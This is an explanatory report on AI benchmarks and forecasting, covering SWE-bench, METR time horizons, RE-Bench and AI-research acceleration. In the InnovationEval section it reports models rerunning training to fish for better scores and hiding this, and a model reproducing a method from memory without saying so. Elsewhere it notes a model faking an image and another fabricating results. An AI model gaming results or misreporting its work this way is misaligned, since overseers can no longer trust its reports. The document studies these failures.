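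The gap may also have widened over time, since the maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 fewer points a year than the automatic scores. But the evidence for this is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only record-setting models are included.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

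The gap affects what a score means more than it affects the date of the signal. If half of the passing patches are good enough to merge, a benchmark score of about 40% means that 20% of tasks have a mergeable patch. The best score had passed 40% by October 2024, when a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49%. The stricter standard would have delayed the signal by only about two months.

Newer tests are meant to measure directly whether a patch is good enough to merge. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote detailed criteria, and a patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it is not a neutral judge, but the score is a useful contrast with the 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

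### Did the agents save time?

A patch that needs correction can still save a programmer time. METR examined this in a randomised trial, published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each on average. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

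The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR points out that leading models could at the time solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The group now thinks the low merge rate makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

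The result applies to a narrow group of developers. They knew their projects very well, which left AI little to add, and the projects had high standards for code. Beginners or people working on unfamiliar programs might have saved time with the same tools.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In February 2026 it reported that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

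METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. These are probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the trial likely understated the benefit. Lowering pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part. Time was also harder to measure because some developers ran several agents at once and did something else in the meantime. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The refusals are some evidence that AI is useful, but the first trial shows that developers can badly misjudge how much time it saves them.

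### Contamination or real progress

SWE-bench scores may well have overstated progress, because models had seen some of the answers and companies had a strong incentive to train for the test. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put its SWE-bench score first when announcing a new model, and that some people's job was to raise the score. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

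The early SWE-bench scores were a fair sign of where coding was heading, because AI did become useful for it. Fable 5 could not have rewritten Bun in Rust by remembering old patches, since no Rust version existed. Training for the benchmark may even have helped, because real programming work also involves repairing programs until all the tests pass. However, the slowdown in METR's first trial shows that AI was not yet useful to everyone in the first half of 2025.

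This defence does not cover the final rise from 81% to 95%, much of which contamination and faulty tests could explain. By then the benchmark could hardly distinguish a model that fixes small bugs from one that can translate half a million lines of code. The human patches in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average. Someone who followed only SWE-bench would have expected models to get better at fixing bugs, but could not have predicted when they would produce whole programs.

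### Two tests built to last longer

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with help from METR, tests work on that larger scale. The model must rebuild an entire program without access to its source code or the internet. It can run the original, read the documentation and use some example tests. To solve a task, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which are hidden. The 25 programs include interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists.

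Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of these, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure.

The best model scored 56% on MirrorCode by early July 2026, about two weeks after the benchmark's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The two figures may not cover the same set of programs, since Epoch AI drops the small programs from its public leaderboard. MirrorCode was released a month after the Bun rewrite, but the figures suggest that models would have passed 20% on it by mid-2025, almost a year before the rewrite, if it had existed then.

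The programs are public, so contamination is possible here too. But models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others they had partly memorized. Epoch AI reports that they also do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones, which would be odd if they were mainly reproducing memorized code. A further rise in scores would be good evidence that agents can build large programs unsupervised from an exact specification. It would be weaker evidence about projects in which the client does not yet know what the program should do.

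The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 paid freelance projects from 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

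When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the first 218 projects graded. Part of the rise came from better elicitation. The testers added a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result, and they allowed Fable 5 $150 per project instead of the usual $50.

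Human judges make the index slow and expensive, but replacing them would have falsely signalled a jump in capability. An automated judge that had agreed with human judges on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times its real score. For example, it missed that the model had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D design.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful as scores on the index rise. They warn that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because each project is well defined and largely self-contained. A rise past 20% would still be a broader signal than any coding score, since it would require progress in design, video and audio as well.

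The index's criterion event would be a change in the freelance market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was already shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. None of this is yet an event that can be dated. The index also complicates the use of task length as a measure of AI ability, because models do no worse on its longer projects than on its shorter ones.

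### The dates

The date SWE-bench Verified became saturated depends on how much its flawed tasks lower the highest achievable score. If they lower it to 83.6%, the saturation threshold of 90% of the usable range is about 75%, which Claude Opus 4.5 had passed by November 2025. If the highest achievable score is still 100%, the benchmark was saturated by June 2026.

| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
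|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | July 2021 | July 2021 | May 2024 | Wide use of coding agents, about November 2025 | 52 months |
| SWE-bench and Verified | October 2023 and August 2024 | August 2024 | Between November 2025 and June 2026 | Wide use of coding agents, about November 2025 | 15 months |
| SWE-bench and Verified | October 2023 and August 2024 | August 2024 | Between November 2025 and June 2026 | Bun rewrite, May 2026 | 21 months |
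| MirrorCode | June 2026 | June 2026 | Not by July 2026 | Bun rewrite, May 2026 | −1 month |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Not by July 2026 | Not by July 2026 | None yet | Undefined |

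## METR's time horizons

METR, which ran the developer trials, directly measures how large a job a model can take on, which a SWE-bench score can't show. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. This is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that the chart of these horizons is endlessly reposted as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers.

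### How METR calculates a horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take people a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer scores every result.

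They then paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and they fitted an S-curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

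Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve used for benchmark scores, with ln *h* as the model's ability and ln *t* as the task's difficulty. Because the formula uses logarithms, moving from one hour to two counts as much as moving from ten to twenty.

The table applies the formula to an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86.

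| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 93% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The hypothetical model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

### The trend and its revisions

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Part of the improvement came from better recovery after mistakes. In samples of failed attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

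In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). The table shows the doubling times on the old and new suites.

| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure since 2019 still uses the original results for the oldest models. Both suites point to faster growth in recent years, but the choice of tasks clearly affects the results. Changing the suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. One possible reason is that the people who estimated the SWE-bench times assumed familiarity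 with the code and so underestimated how long the easier repairs would take an outsider.

Some parts of the scale are also easier to cross than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes on the revised suite) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), the horizon doubled about four times. Roughly three of those doublings were below 30 minutes, so progress in those two years may look faster than it was.

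### Testing the extrapolation

The period after Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner test, because its horizon was already past the easy stretch. Anthropic released the model in February 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 56 minutes on the original suite and 60 on the revised one. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a little over eleven months later. The projection is:

horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

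A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months grows to 3.0 hours in eleven months, after 1.57 doublings. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 6.7 hours in the same period, after 2.75 doublings. Starting from 56 minutes lowers these results only slightly, to 2.8 and 6.3 hours.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95% interval began at 5.3 hours, so the projection from a seven-month doubling time was too low even allowing for measurement error, while the projection from a four-month doubling time was within the interval. The horizon had grown from one hour to 12 in eleven months, doubling about every three months. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up since 2024, but the long-run seven-month trend gave a forecast only a quarter of METR's estimate.

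People who adjusted the trend by judgement also made errors in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours that month. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, and seven weeks later called it much too conservative.

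### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a model's 50% point accurately only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the suite, and the best models reliably completed all but about a dozen tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

The estimates became so uncertain because they depended heavily on a few hard tasks. If the only hard tasks are 20 that take people eight hours each, and β is again 0.86, a model that completes 12 of them has a horizon of about 13 hours. A model that completes 15 has a horizon of about 29 hours, more than twice as long. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an upper bound of 66 hours, and another published figure is 60, so the true horizon could have been five times the estimate.

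In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. At the same time, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart could still show that models were improving, but developers could no longer use it to argue that a model was incapable of a week's work.

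Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A new suite may also be saturated by the time it is ready.

METR published an extended task suite on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

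METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September 2026, 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over those 19 months, a seven-month doubling time would have raised the horizon to 6.6 hours, and a four-month doubling time would have raised it to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the task suites differ. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the recent pace continues, models will reach it around mid-2027.

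### Day-long work in real use

The natural real-world event to compare with the time horizon is agents completing a day's software work. The clearest dated case is the Bun rewrite of May 2026, which a person supervised throughout. The rewrite was far more than a day's work, so agents probably completed day-long jobs earlier without anyone recording the date.

A time horizon of one hour in February 2025 has to double three times to reach an eight-hour working day. That takes until November 2026 if it doubles every seven months, and until February 2026 if it doubles every four. The Bun rewrite came between these dates. This projection was more useful for planning than SWE-bench scores.

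But the forecast looks good partly because the event is favourable to it. Agents do not yet reliably complete ordinary day-long work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate time horizons on the work their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. METR did not measure these longer horizons; Naam inferred them from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

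Some of the gap may depend on whose time is counted. METR's contractors were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If OpenAI and Google count the time of their own experienced staff, this difference could reduce the gap from 33–41 times to about 2–8 times. However, the 5-to-18-fold difference comes from a small set of issues and may not hold elsewhere.

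The difference in familiarity also helps explain the slowdown in METR's first developer trial. The tasks took expert maintainers about two hours but could have taken an outsider 10 to 36 hours, and the best models at the time had horizons of about one hour.

### Tidy tasks

Critics often object that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and vague goals. METR agrees, and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, but it defends the trend. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the work. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the length of the horizons differed greatly between fields.

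This defence would fail if progress on real work were slower, as Naam argues. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company cannot establish that progress on real work is slower, particularly if employees gave the models harder work as the models improved. But these data are more direct evidence about real work than METR's messiness scores, which come from tasks that a computer could still grade.

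The November suite tests the objection with tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while all models from a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few such tasks to estimate a trend, so the doubling time of 3.6 months applies only to work with checkable answers.

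### Uncertain human times

The human times on the chart are less reliable than they appear. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite, and METR's calculation leaves out the time they spent on failed attempts. In the January 2026 suite, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Most of the times in the November suite are also estimates.

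METR argues that an error in a task's length shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. An outside check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), largely supports this. It recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

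ErnestScribbler could not rule out that the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled. If they were, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports, which would change the trend.

### The 50% standard

One objection to measuring the horizon at 50% success is that few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that the horizon at 80% has doubled about as fast (every 204 days, compared with 207 at 50%), and it expects the same at higher success rates. It does not publish a horizon at 99% because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

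The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve used earlier, the invented model with a 60-minute horizon succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 17 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative in which the success rate falls exponentially with task length, halving with each additional hour for this model. The 99% horizon would then be about 52 seconds, three times as long, although the 50% horizon is 60 minutes on both curves.

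A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's reliability varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks suit the model can therefore get more reliable work from it than the average suggests. For unsupervised work, though, the 50% horizon clearly overstates what the model can do.

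### What hours add to an index

Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons correlated closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index until METR's task suite saturated. Up to that point, the horizons therefore added little to the index for ranking models or detecting a change of pace.

Measuring the horizon in hours gave forecasters an obvious threshold for a day's programming, eight hours, which index points did not offer. They could therefore predict when agents would reach it before any agent had done such work. But the unit is easy to misread, because an hour of a contractor's time on a tidy task represents much less than an hour of an expert's ordinary work. Forecasting when agents will do a company's own day-long jobs requires adjusting for both differences, which could add several doublings to the horizon needed.

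### The dates

A time horizon has no maximum, so the 20% mark has to refer to the share of the suite's tasks that models complete. The best models already completed about half of the tasks when METR published its results in March 2025, so the signal date is March 2025. The date on which a model passed 90% is not public, so the saturation date is the date of METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours.

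| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | March 2025 | March 2025 | About May 2026 | Day-long software work in real use, by May 2026 (Bun rewrite) | At most 14 months |

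## Tests of AI research ability

As agents take on longer tasks, developers watch their ability to do AI research most closely. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the one before. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro lists the danger that progress becomes too fast for human oversight and governments to respond. Google tracks acceleration (research goes faster) and automation (research needs fewer people) separately because either could increase some risks without the other.

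### RE-Bench

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to measure how far AI could automate this research. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2 or speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs calculations on a graphics chip. The model receives working code for each problem and has to improve its performance as much as possible. One problem may measure running time and another prediction error, so METR converts the results to a common scale:

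score = (model's result − starting result) / (expert's result − starting result)

If a problem's starting code has an error rate of 40% and the expert's solution has 30%, a model that gets the error down to 32% scores 0.8, and one that gets it down to 25% scores 1.5. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. Epoch AI puts the highest possible score at between 1.25 and 2.53, depending on the problem, and the highest possible average at 1.82.

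At the end of 2024, the best score was 0.61, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later it was 1.13, by Gemini 3 Pro. Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast was that a model would reach 1 in December 2026, about a year after that. But Gemini 3 Pro's result covers only five of the seven problems. To average 1 over all seven, it would have to have averaged about 0.68 on the other two.

A score above 1 on RE-Bench does not mean that AI can do an expert's job. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's problems are unusually clean, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. RE-Bench also sets the goal and the measure of success, which researchers normally have to choose for themselves.

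Two OpenAI benchmarks cover other parts of AI research. MLE-bench, from October 2024, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The best system at release scored 16.9%, the share of contests in which its entry would have won a medal. In PaperBench, from April 2025, a model has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. The best score at release was 21%. Neither test requires a new idea, because people had already decided which problems were worth working on.

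### How fast research went in 2026

These benchmarks might provide early warning of AI speeding up AI research. Evidence from inside three leading developers appeared in the autumn of 2026, but it does not measure the same thing at each developer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

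These rates are less exact than they look. OpenAI explained in an earlier report, from September, that it used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 had an uncertain outcome, and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

A higher success rate also does not speed up research by the same proportion. Suppose that agents take over a share *p* of the researchers' work, but that instructing and checking them still takes a fraction *q* of the time people used to spend on it. The largest possible speed-up is then:

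speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p·q)

If *p* is 46% and checking takes no time, research can go at most 1.85 times as fast. If checking takes a quarter of the time the tasks originally took, the limit falls to 1.53. Even these limits are generous, because OpenAI's 46% refers to tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not to all their work. OpenAI is also cautious, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work, and researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before. But the company's computing capacity had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without the agents.

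At Anthropic, the best evidence is about how fast research is improving the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work at the company, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

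This estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The recorded scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

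METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace of progress has doubled, the 80% estimate means that AI adds four-fifths of the old pace, and progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace is only 1.4 times what it was, AI adds about a third of the old pace. The 80% estimate applies to the autumn of 2026. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, so nobody can say exactly when AI started to make a large difference.

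By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Kavukcuoglu's claim and the October report can both be true if AI helps with many steps but does not yet make the whole process much faster, or if the change came after the report. The report is the stronger evidence, because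 quick releases mostly show how fast a company launches products.

On this evidence, AI has probably accelerated research at one company, by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's 46% success rate for agents neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it doesn't measure how fast OpenAI's models improve. Google's index is more comparable with Anthropic's, and their results may differ because of a real difference between the companies.

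### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI research that is hard to apply because speed is difficult to measure. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

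METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, a measured value of 1.97 is no more reassuring than one of 2.03. A numerical threshold makes a warning easier to check afterwards only if the measurement is precise enough to show which side of the threshold a model is on.

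### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval directly tests a harder part of research, coming up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. For the first round, Epoch chose a human-written paper that two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen. The paper introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model was given a strong existing method and had to develop a new one that improved on it. The models each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and worked without internet access. Epoch then compared their improvements with SDPO's.

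On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from older techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, even though their reasoning showed they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. Someone would have to check every result from such a model, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

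Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So even when the models had the right idea, they had trouble making it work.

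The test covers only one discovery, and it compares AI with a successful human result rather than a typical one. Many human researchers with 3,000 hours of computing time would also fail to find anything as good as SDPO, so a score of 15% does not mean that an AI has 15% of a typical researcher's ability.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions with unpublished answers. Agents did all the engineering on two such questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. This fits with Epoch's findings and with the high scores on RE-Bench. Models are good at improving a score on a metric that someone else has chosen, and much worse at deciding what to try and judging whether the result means anything.

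Despite these failures, agents could speed up a company's research long before any model can do research alone. The company's researchers can supply the ideas and judgement and leave the engineering to agents.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to rule out dangerous research ability when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each higher level, and released Opus 4.6 at level 3. A model reaches level 4 for AI research if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

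Anthropic could cite earlier models' failures on automated tests as evidence that they had not reached level 4. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with Opus 4.6, which states that the model had saturated most of these tests. The tests therefore no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out level 4. One test required the model to make a program run faster, with a threshold of a 100-fold speed-up. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

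Making one program faster is a small part of a researcher's job, so this result did not show that the model could replace one. But it left Anthropic without a failed test to rely on, and the decision was based mainly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. They said the model could not do the work of an entry-level colleague. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output.

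METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

The missing answer matters less than the other problems. If 15 randomly chosen researchers all answer no, we can be 95% confident that at most 18% of their colleagues would answer yes. With 16 answers, the limit is 17%. However, neither calculation helps if the researchers share a mistaken view of the model, or if Anthropic asked the wrong question.

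METR's review suggests that the question was too narrow, because research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. Six months later, METR reported that this had probably happened at Anthropic. The productivity estimates may have been the more useful part of the survey for early warning, though they varied too widely to be reliable.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic also relied on internal tests and monitoring that it had not published.

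In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought releasing the model was right, but he warned that the process was breaking down and could not be trusted to give the right answer for Opus 5. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described specific cases in which the model fell short of human researchers, such as by fabricating something or ignoring a correction. Such cases are more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but outsiders can't tell how common they are.

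### Why fixed tests no longer set upper bounds

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, argued in early 2026 that the trouble with Opus 4.6 was part of a general problem. To justify releasing a model because of its low score, developers need a test that the model fails and that any dangerous model would pass. Frontier models were close to passing all the available tests, including METR's own long software tasks. Chan expected that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities.

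Harder tests quickly become more expensive to create. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA had cost about $100,000 to create, and timing people on longer tasks for METR's suite could cost more than ten times as much. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks would have to be about ten times as long after a year to be equally hard for models (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), and timing people on them would cost about ten times as much. A developer could afford this for a few years, but people would need months to complete the tasks, and models would improve in the meantime.

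Unsolved problems avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has to time a human solution and no answer can be in the training data. A model that solves one has also produced something useful. Each problem can be used only once, since later models may have learned the published solution, but testers can give it to several models at the same time. Failure is hard to interpret, because a problem no expert has solved may be far harder than anything a dangerous model would need to do. Unsolved problems are therefore better at revealing new abilities than at ruling them out.

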